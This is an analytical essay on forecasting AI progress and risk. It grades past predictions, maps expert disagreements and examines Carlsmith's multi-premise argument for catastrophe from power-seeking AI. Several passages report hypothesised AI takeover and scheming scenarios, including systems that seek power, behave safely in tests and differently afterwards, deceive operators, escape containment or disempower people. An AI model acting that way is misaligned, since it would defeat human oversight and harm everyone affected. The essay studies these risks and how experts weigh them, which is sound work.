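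AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd's praise of company leaders. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, four had failed. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said it would be writing 90% of code that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton had claimed earlier that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The site deliberately picks the most prominent claims, so its 80% failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true late, whereas Todd considers how late. Both assessments would be easier to judge if the leaders had given a probability for each of several dates.

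### The famous problems in mathematics

The largest forecasting error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The same survey a year earlier had put it 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so if anything the predicted date had moved later.

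In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd adds that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median date does not tell us what probability the researchers gave to 2026. If we assume that the chance was the same every year, a median about 30 years away implies roughly a 5% chance within the first two. Other groups expected a solution sooner:

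- The panel's experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives their figure for 2030 as 20%.
- Seventeen forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and gave about a 26% chance to a date before 2030, although they were predicting something harder. The AI had to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result.
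- Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such results, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no number to score, but he was wrong on any ordinary reading of the phrase.

This single surprise isn't enough to rank all these people. But it counts against treating AI researchers as experts on when AI will do something, because their work gives them little practice at predicting this. Todd's error may be more instructive than theirs because he stated the assumption behind it. He had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights, and the gap turned out to be small. Anyone who based other forecasts on the same assumption has reason to revise them too.

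### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Results for groups hide the differences between the individuals people quote. Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI catastrophe for longer than anyone, and by 2022 he considered it almost certain. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how machines more intelligent than people would arrive. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build a program clever enough to rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that the world's economic output could then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought this scenario neglected computing power and the amount of knowledge a mind needs.

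In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) thinks events have favored Hanson's side of his debate with Yudkowsky, since huge amounts of computing power and data have driven recent progress. He adds that Hanson didn't foresee anything like today's systems either. Yudkowsky believes his own views held up better, because AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, surprised people who expected gradual change. The two hadn't agreed on a list of dated predictions, so each side can cite the events that support it.

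Yudkowsky did later agree on a dated question with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects progress to be smoother. It was whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records probabilities of 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that the answer was yes. The likelihood ratio is

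0.16 / 0.08 = 2

in Yudkowsky's favour. Had no system won gold, it would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's.

This was probably not a fair test of their wider views. If it had been, a listener who had trusted both men equally should now give 67% to Yudkowsky's. Christiano had warned that the question mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and neither man had spent long on it. One reader thought a ratio of 1.05 would be more reasonable than 2. Yudkowsky's figure is less impressive than it looks, because he too thought gold unlikely. Another reader had said 30%, which beats Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. But the tournament's superforecasters had said 2.3% on much the same question, so Yudkowsky beat them by a ratio of 7.

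Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his other beliefs, which few experts do in such detail. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better tests, including something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before, in Christiano's words, "the end of days". Yudkowsky expects life to look fairly normal until shortly before a catastrophe, and he forecasts the years before it by extending trends, as other forecasters do. If he believes this, he isn't evading a test, but his record on ordinary questions, good or bad, is little evidence about the part of his view that alarms people.

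Garfinkel's essay makes the best-known case against deferring to Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom from AI at around 50%, but Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's arguments at the time had gaps too large to support that figure. Garfinkel concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who has spent a lot of time on the subject.

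Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked these examples because they were bad, and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The examples show that Yudkowsky has made serious mistakes, but not whether others in the field would look better if someone searched their old writings as thoroughly. Some of Yudkowsky's critics also refuse to count his vaguer successes as a track record because he attached no probabilities to them. This rule is reasonable, but it also excludes most of Garfinkel's examples.

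Others replied that a mixed record is to be expected from the first person to raise a question. Such a person will say many things that turn out wrong, while people who stay quiet or repeat the average opinion of their colleagues will have no embarrassing errors on record. On this view, Yudkowsky has proved to be one of the best thinkers on a very difficult subject, and marking him down for his errors would discourage people from sharing new ideas.

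Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and estimating probabilities reliably are different talents. A pioneer's record of raising important questions is a good guide to which dangers to investigate, but not to whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 99%, so Garfinkel seems to be right about estimating that chance. His examples don't show that Yudkowsky's estimates are worse than other people's, but nobody has produced a record that would justify preferring Yudkowsky's.

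### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually large number of checkable claims. Published in April 2025, it is a period-by-period story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human abilities. Because it describes a single path, it has no probabilities from which to calculate a Brier score. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 50% would mean that changes that take one year in the scenario are taking two in reality.

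In February 2026 they put the pace for 2025 at about 65%, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The choice of method matters, since averaging all the individual predictions gives 75% instead. Some of the results were:

| | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
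| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. They also admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong to have China merge its AI companies' projects into a national effort by mid-2026. Todd notes that the scenario has the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

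Then, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that the world was five months ahead of the scenario on one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If it is about right, forecasters whom many readers considered alarmist had underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress.

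Other forecasters did the same. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that a related measure of progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. That question is still open, but a twofold speed-up by late 2026 should raise both figures.

Assessments of *AI 2027* have thus depended on when they were made. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI had improved somewhat faster than its historical rate that year but had not made the very rapid gains he had thought possible. The scenario's authors also pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward three times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August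 2026 his median was November 2027, and in November all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive during 2027.

If someone uses all their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction might mean the authors were reacting too slowly, though this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Their revisions in both directions do show that their beliefs respond to evidence, which can't be said of most people with a reputation to protect on this subject.

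Their critics should be judged the same way. FutureSearch (2025), which helped with the scenario's forecast, expected programs better than any human programmer to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace is closer to that pace than to a third of it. But this figure is an average of many indicators along the way, while FutureSearch forecast when a particular ability would arrive, so it could still be right if the final steps are slow. A critic who only called the scenario science fiction made no forecast, and deserves no credit for the parts of the scenario that failed.

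### Capability forecasts and alignment forecasts

Nearly all scored forecasts about AI concern capability, meaning what AI systems can do, how soon they can do it and how much money they earn. The danger from AI also depends on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. An extremely capable system could do exactly what people want or pursue something else.

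Some forecasting questions that sound as if they are about safety are about capability. In Epoch AI's survey, the median participant gave a 30% chance that during 2025 OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it, which shows that the participants underestimated what the models could do. The result doesn't show whether they were right about how the models behave when nobody asks for such help.

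*AI 2027* did contain a prediction closer to alignment. It said that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. AI Futures Project names a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded cases in which users deliberately provoked the system, and users had partly provoked this one, so AI Futures Project could not say whether the prediction had failed. Even a clear answer would reveal little about systems much more capable than Grok.

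In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace the best researchers. Their record on *AI 2027* gives some support to the first claim but little to the second, because they have not shown that people who are good at predicting the pace of AI are also good at predicting whether alignment will succeed.

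Capability forecasts do matter for estimating risk, because they predict how fast AI will progress. In May and June 2026 the panel's experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the organisers defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

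| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Panellists of all opinions agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to take precautions before a catastrophe on this scale. So the figures combine judgements about at least three things: what AI can do, whether it is aligned and how people respond.

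We can work out how far agreement about speed would bring the concerned expert and the sceptic together. Suppose both accept that rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress does, and for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. The concerned expert gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%. To arrive at their overall figures of 20% and 0.12%, they must hold roughly these views:

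| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 4.8% | 24% |
| Sceptic | 0.07% | 0.33% |

If both then learn that progress is rapid, the sceptic's estimate nearly triples, but the concerned expert's is still about 70 times as high, down from about 170 times. On these assumptions, fully answering the question that AI forecasters have studied most would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

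The institute first presented the panel's estimate of rapid progress as a 23% chance by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that, after criticism, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of the panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert could give that answer either because they were sure opinion would be divided in this way or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose the rapid scenario.

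Estimates of very small risks are even more fragile. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The 2% and the 10% above both come from the same way of asking, so the ratio between them may be more reliable than either number.

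Forecasts about the speed of AI progress would not distinguish between two people who already agreed about it. Suppose both are sure that AI will surpass the best humans by 2030, but one thinks developers have a 95% chance of aligning it and the other thinks 40%. They could give identical forecasts for every benchmark, every company's revenue and every mathematical problem. The likelihood ratio between them would be 1 on each question, so the results would not favor either person, however many questions they answered.

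## Breaking opposing arguments into premises

When two people disagree even though their forecasts agree, someone has to write out both arguments to find where they differ. One way to do this is with an argument map, a diagram or list that shows which premises count for or against which conclusions.

### How to draw a map

The first step is to state the conclusion in words that the other side would deny. Suppose the concerned expert concludes that AI systems will escape human control this century, and gives three reasons:

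1. Companies will build AI systems that plan better than people do.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that nobody intended.
3. Those systems will try to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal.

All three could be true and the conclusion false, because the systems might try to gain power and fail. She must also be assuming a fourth premise:

4. People will not stop them in time.

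People tend to leave out premises that seem obvious to them, so the missing premises are often the most revealing part of a map. A hostile mapmaker can also fill them in unfairly. "Nobody can ever stop an AI system" would complete the argument too, but it claims far more than the argument needs and is much easier to attack. The expert should therefore confirm that she accepts every premise the mapmaker adds.

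The next step is to mark whether the premises support the conclusion jointly or separately. The concerned expert's argument depends on all four of her premises, so it fails if any of them is false. The sceptic might give two separate reasons for his view: companies will test their systems because disasters are expensive, and governments will shut down any system that misbehaves. If she refutes one, the other still supports his view.

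Both of his reasons are objections to premise 4. His reason about testing also depends on an unstated premise, that a dangerous system will act the same way in tests as it does later. The concerned expert denies this, since a system that plans well might act safely until the tests are over.

The experts can now look for the earliest premise on which they disagree. If the sceptic accepts premises 1 to 3, it may be the one about tests. They also disagree about whether companies will release dangerous systems, but the sceptic might change his mind about that if he came to believe that tests miss the danger. If so, that disagreement follows from the one about tests. Once they know the underlying disagreement, they can choose a remedy, since an experiment can help with a dispute about causes but not one about values.

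The method has several origins. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin highlighted the often unstated rule that connects evidence to a claim. In *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod charted the causal claims in policymakers' documents. Most evidence that mapping improves reasoning comes from teaching. Students who practise it have tended to gain more on critical thinking tests than students on ordinary courses, though few of these comparisons assigned students at random. These results also don't show that maps help experts, who already reason well, to settle a dispute.

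### Mapping 9,182 disagreements

Drawing maps by hand is slow, and the experts may not be available to answer questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to map what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models summarised each guest's views, then extracted the conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

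This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one unstated premise. The guests stated nearly all their facts and forecasts, but left about 40% of their values and definitions unstated.

On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person, gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as incompatible, meaning that nobody could hold both conclusions. They then identified contradictory premises and checked whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers settled another one. The roots were the contradictions that would remain.

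| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts (what will happen) | 11% | 26% |
| Facts (what is or was so) | 39% | 19% |
| Values (what is good or bad) | 17% | 11% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Facts were the most common kind of premise overall but only half as common among the roots, so optimists and pessimists seem to agree about much of what is already known. They mostly disagree about what will happen and why.

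In disputes about AI and jobs, by contrast, nearly half the root disagreements were about forecasts. In disputes about AI and human relationships, values played a larger part. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, said that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure.

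The guests may have hidden their values, which would make the 11% too low. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recovered unstated values, and that months of discussion between the concerned and sceptical groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues also pointed to disagreements about causes and forecasts. This reply is fair when the question is how large the risk is, since hardly anyone on either side wants humanity to die out, but not when the question is whether to halt AI development.

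### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs shows how much judgment a map requires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, concluded that people can manage its catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The models found seven disagreements, three of them roots:

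| Kind | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems | AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and interact with malicious people |
| Cause | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them | Existential risks allow no second chance |
| Fact | New technologies have always brought countermeasures | Existential risks allow no second chance |

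The models traced the other four disagreements to the forecast. They were about whether developers can add safeguards step by step, whether developers can make AI obedient, whether better systems are safer, and which comparison fits AI best. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades, and Yampolskiy compared permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine.

A reader might draw this map differently. Yampolskiy doesn't say in his forecast that progress will be sudden. He could accept that it will be gradual and still think that nobody can prove a self-modifying program safe, so some of the four disagreements are probably roots too. And "no second chance" is true of any existential catastrophe by definition, so LeCun doesn't need to deny it. He thinks people will contain failures before they become that serious, so the two men seem to disagree about whether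 people will succeed every time.

LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions may be compatible. If the chance of losing control of AI were 0.1% a year, many people would call the risk manageable, but over a thousand years it would add up to 63%. It would help if the two agreed on a period and a probability before arguing about premises.

The overall percentages therefore depend on many debatable decisions. When both models found the same conflict, they classified it the same way about 85% of the time, but they located it in exactly the same premises only 60% of the time. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries written by the models and did not check the disagreements.

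The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 9,182 pairs come from 193 conclusions. When Koçak and colleagues resampled the conclusions to allow for this, causes were still clearly over-represented among the roots, by somewhere between 6 and 17 percentage points. But all the speakers were guests of one host, and in most pairs the two never spoke to each other. If they had, one might have conceded a point or explained that the other had misunderstood.

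Another limit, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, is that the five kinds of premise do not include a separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence. This matters especially for hard-to-test questions. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk yield no testable predictions and so are not science. Yudkowsky argued that the critical moment will come when an AI system can deceive its operators or escape containment. Andreessen is objecting to the kind of evidence, whereas Yudkowsky is making a claim about AI.

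### Putting probabilities on the premises

Even an accurate argument map doesn't show how strongly people disagree about each premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability for each of six premises that together imply a catastrophe by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

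Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, invited others to review the argument and give their own figures. The table includes estimates from two of the reviewers, Garfinkel and Lifland, and the median answers of a group of superforecasters from May 2023.

| Premise | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 30% | 65% | 65% | 80% |
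| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 15% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 30% | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 95% | 40% |
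| All six multiplied | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith called his 5% highly unstable. His low and high estimates for the premises gave overall figures from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his own overall figure to more than 10%. The overall estimates of twelve individual reviewers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

The table is more useful than the totals because it shows where Garfinkel and Lifland disagree. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's, and the largest difference is on premise 3, where Lifland's estimate is five times Garfinkel's. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Lifland worried that many developers would all have to avoid disaster. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only 35%.

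The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three, so their lower total did not come from doubts about the technology, as the total alone might suggest. Premise 6 also depends partly on values, which skill at forecasting elections or prices does little to settle. A person who thinks AI systems might run the world well could regard losing power to them as less than a catastrophe.

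Progress since 2021 has made the first premise more likely. If all of them now treated it as certain and kept their other figures the same, Garfinkel's total would rise to 1.4%, Carlsmith's to 8% and Lifland's to 46%. Lifland's would still be 34 times Garfinkel's.

Moderate differences on several premises can produce a very large difference in the total. Six premises at 80% multiply to 26%, and six at 50% multiply to 1.6%. The concerned expert's 20% is about 170 times the sceptic's 0.12%, but a difference of a factor of about 2.35 on each of six premises is enough to produce that gap. She could give every premise 76.5% and he could give every premise 32.6%, and neither estimate is extreme. If they came to agree completely on one premise, her total would still be about 70 times his.

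### Whether multiplying makes risks look too small

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one and a 2% chance overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about this forecast, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy and says it has three parts: people don't revise later probabilities enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true, they forget there may be other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

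A common cause can make the first of these errors very large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies are competent at handling AI. If they are incompetent, each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if they are competent, each has a 5% chance. Every premise then has a probability of 50% when considered alone, but the chance that all six are true is

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.05⁶ ≈ 37%

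instead of 1.6%. To get this answer by multiplying, someone would have to give the first premise 50% and each later one more than 90%, because every premise that comes true is further evidence of incompetence. With 70% and 30% in place of 95% and 5%, the answer is 6%, still nearly four times as high as 1.6%.

Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, makes this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He says that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about every step, their overall answers will drift towards 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. When he tested himself, his probabilities for a three-premise version of the argument multiplied to 77% and those for the six-premise version to 69%, although his opinions hadn't changed. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

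The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a slightly different set from Carlsmith's, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training. An author who wants a low estimate of the risk can keep splitting the argument for catastrophe into more premises. Soares shows that someone who wants a high estimate can do the same with the argument for survival. If survival requires twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, its probability is 22.5%.

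Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He defined each probability as conditional on the earlier premises, and wrote a three-premise version that also gave about 5%. This was a weak test, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent. He replied to Soares that people might survive without all three of those conditions. He also argued that some stories do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, the probability should account for all three events. When premises share a common cause, he suggests making that cause a separate premise.

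One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that freezing the dead will allow doctors to revive them. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In a reply reproduced below Yudkowsky's post, he said his probabilities were already conditional and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

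The multiplication rule is correct, so the objection is to the numbers people put into it. People can guard against the problem by estimating the total directly before looking at the product, then explaining any large difference. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median answers. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because the median of many people's totals need not equal the product of their median answers. But direct estimates have biases too, and a mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong.

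The breakdown needs a separate line for other routes to a catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions dangerous systems that someone releases by accident or builds out of curiosity, and would add a percentage point or two for these. That would change a 5% estimate little but make a small one many times larger. If the sceptic reaches 0.12% by multiplying, he must also believe that all the routes he left out add up to much less than 0.12%, which is a strong claim about things he hasn't thought of.

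### What a map leaves out

People sometimes judge well but can state few of their premises. The nurses who recognised infections before blood tests detected them could not at first explain how, so a map of their reasons would have looked weak. Two experts can list the same considerations but give them different weights. Adding probabilities to the map records those weights, but not the experience that produced them.

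One difference in how two people picture the world can also appear on a map as several disagreements. Soares expects AI to become dangerous abruptly, since someone who is 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't have 90% of its power. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes were poor and then improved steadily. If Soares is right, developers will have less time to learn how to build safe systems. People would also be unlikely to get a warning that did a trillion dollars of damage and survive it, because a system able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone. This difference affects premises 3, 4 and 5, and two people could argue about each premise for a long time without discussing whether AI will become dangerous abruptly.

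Soares also used his own idea of a dangerous AI system because Carlsmith's definition didn't fit how he thinks. He warned that this difference might explain some of their apparent disagreement.

Finally, an expert may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where it fails. In 2020, researchers had people debate physics questions and found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument whose flaw an equally able opponent could not find. This can happen even when both sides are honest. If an argument has 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, there is a 39% chance that at least one is unsound, but someone who checks only one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

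An expert who accepts every step of such an argument but doubts its conclusion may therefore be reasonable. But a stubborn person can respond to a sound argument in the same way. One way to tell them apart is to ask for a second, shorter argument that reaches the same conclusion by different steps. If nobody can produce one, the doubter has a better case.

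## Finding the questions that would change each side's mind

An argument map shows where two people disagree, but many of their disagreements may not affect their conclusions. The concerned expert could convince the sceptic that AI companies are careless, but he might still put the risk at 0.12% because he expects governments to step in. To make progress, the two need to find a crux, which is a claim or future observation that would substantially change a person's view of the disputed question.

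### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a technique called double crux for finding a crux that both sides share. Suppose Alice thinks schools should require uniforms and Bob thinks they shouldn't. CFAR advises them to look for another statement they disagree about, one that would change Alice's mind about uniforms if it were false and Bob's if it were true. One such statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

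The technique has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Define the terms and pick a specific case. People can more easily decide whether Steve should have said hello yesterday than whether he should be more sociable.
3. Have each person list their own cruxes separately, then compare the lists.
4. Imagine learning that the shared crux is true, then that it is false, and check whether each person would really change their mind.
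5. Repeat the process with the crux as the new disagreement, until it leads to something they can look up or test.

The separate lists save time because people know their own beliefs better than their opponents do. In an ordinary argument, someone may spend ten minutes proving a point that could never have changed the listener's mind.

The concerned expert and the sceptic might consider the premise that safety tests reveal dangerous behaviour. The sceptic says he would worry much more if he learned that tests miss it. But the concerned expert might hardly worry less if she learned that tests catch it, because she thinks companies under pressure would ignore the results. The premise is then a crux only for the sceptic, and they have to keep looking for one that would change both their minds.

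Many people's positions don't depend on any single belief. CFAR acknowledges that someone may have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough to support it. CFAR also relies on experience from its workshops rather than controlled comparisons, and its handbook chapter on the technique, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative". Some of the benefit may come simply from two people explaining their reasons instead of trying to win.

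### How much an answer would change one person's mind

Few people would switch from yes to no on a question like AI catastrophe, but many would revise a probability. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on the study behind our two experts, therefore measures cruxes with probabilities. Each participant estimates the chance that some event will happen, usually by 2030, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if it does. The chance of a catastrophe if the event doesn't happen can then be calculated, because a person's current probability of catastrophe must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is.

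The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, since

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

They also imply that the event has a 25% chance of happening if no catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if one is. So by her own account, the event would be 5-to-1 evidence against catastrophe.

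The institute's value of information is the improvement she expects in her log score on the catastrophe question from learning whether the event happened. If *p* is her present credence, *p*₁ her credence if the event happens and *p*₀ her credence if it doesn't, then

value of information = P(event) × K(*p*₁, *p*) + P(no event) × K(*p*₀, *p*)

where

K(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

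K is the gain that someone who believes *a* expects from reporting *a* instead of *b*. Here it is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't, so the value is

0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

(The institute uses logarithms to base 10, which only changes the units.) An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562 to her, so the event is about 5% as informative as the oracle. This was typical of the study. The median value of a participant's best question was 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

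A dramatic event can have little value of information if it is very unlikely. The sceptics would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, but they gave those disasters a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. Red flags help in deciding when to sound an alarm, but the sceptics will probably learn very little by waiting for one.

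### Whether an answer would bring two people together

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them closer. To measure this, we need a measure of how far apart they are. The institute adds what each would expect to gain in log score by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. For credences *a* and *b*, this simplifies to

disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × ln(odds of *a* / odds of *b*)

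The value of discrimination is two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once the answer to a question is known. To calculate the expected disagreement, the institute combines their probabilities for the event into one by multiplying their odds and taking the square root.

In one of the institute's examples, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and puts the chance of doom at 60%. Bob puts both at 1%. If AGI arrives, both will put the chance of doom at 60%. If it doesn't, Alice will stay at 60% and Bob will drop to 0.4%. Their disagreement is 2.95 now, and it will fall to 0 if AGI arrives or rise to 3.53 if it doesn't. Their combined probability of AGI is 50%, so the expected disagreement is 1.77. The value of discrimination is the expected reduction, about 1.2, or 40% of the present disagreement.

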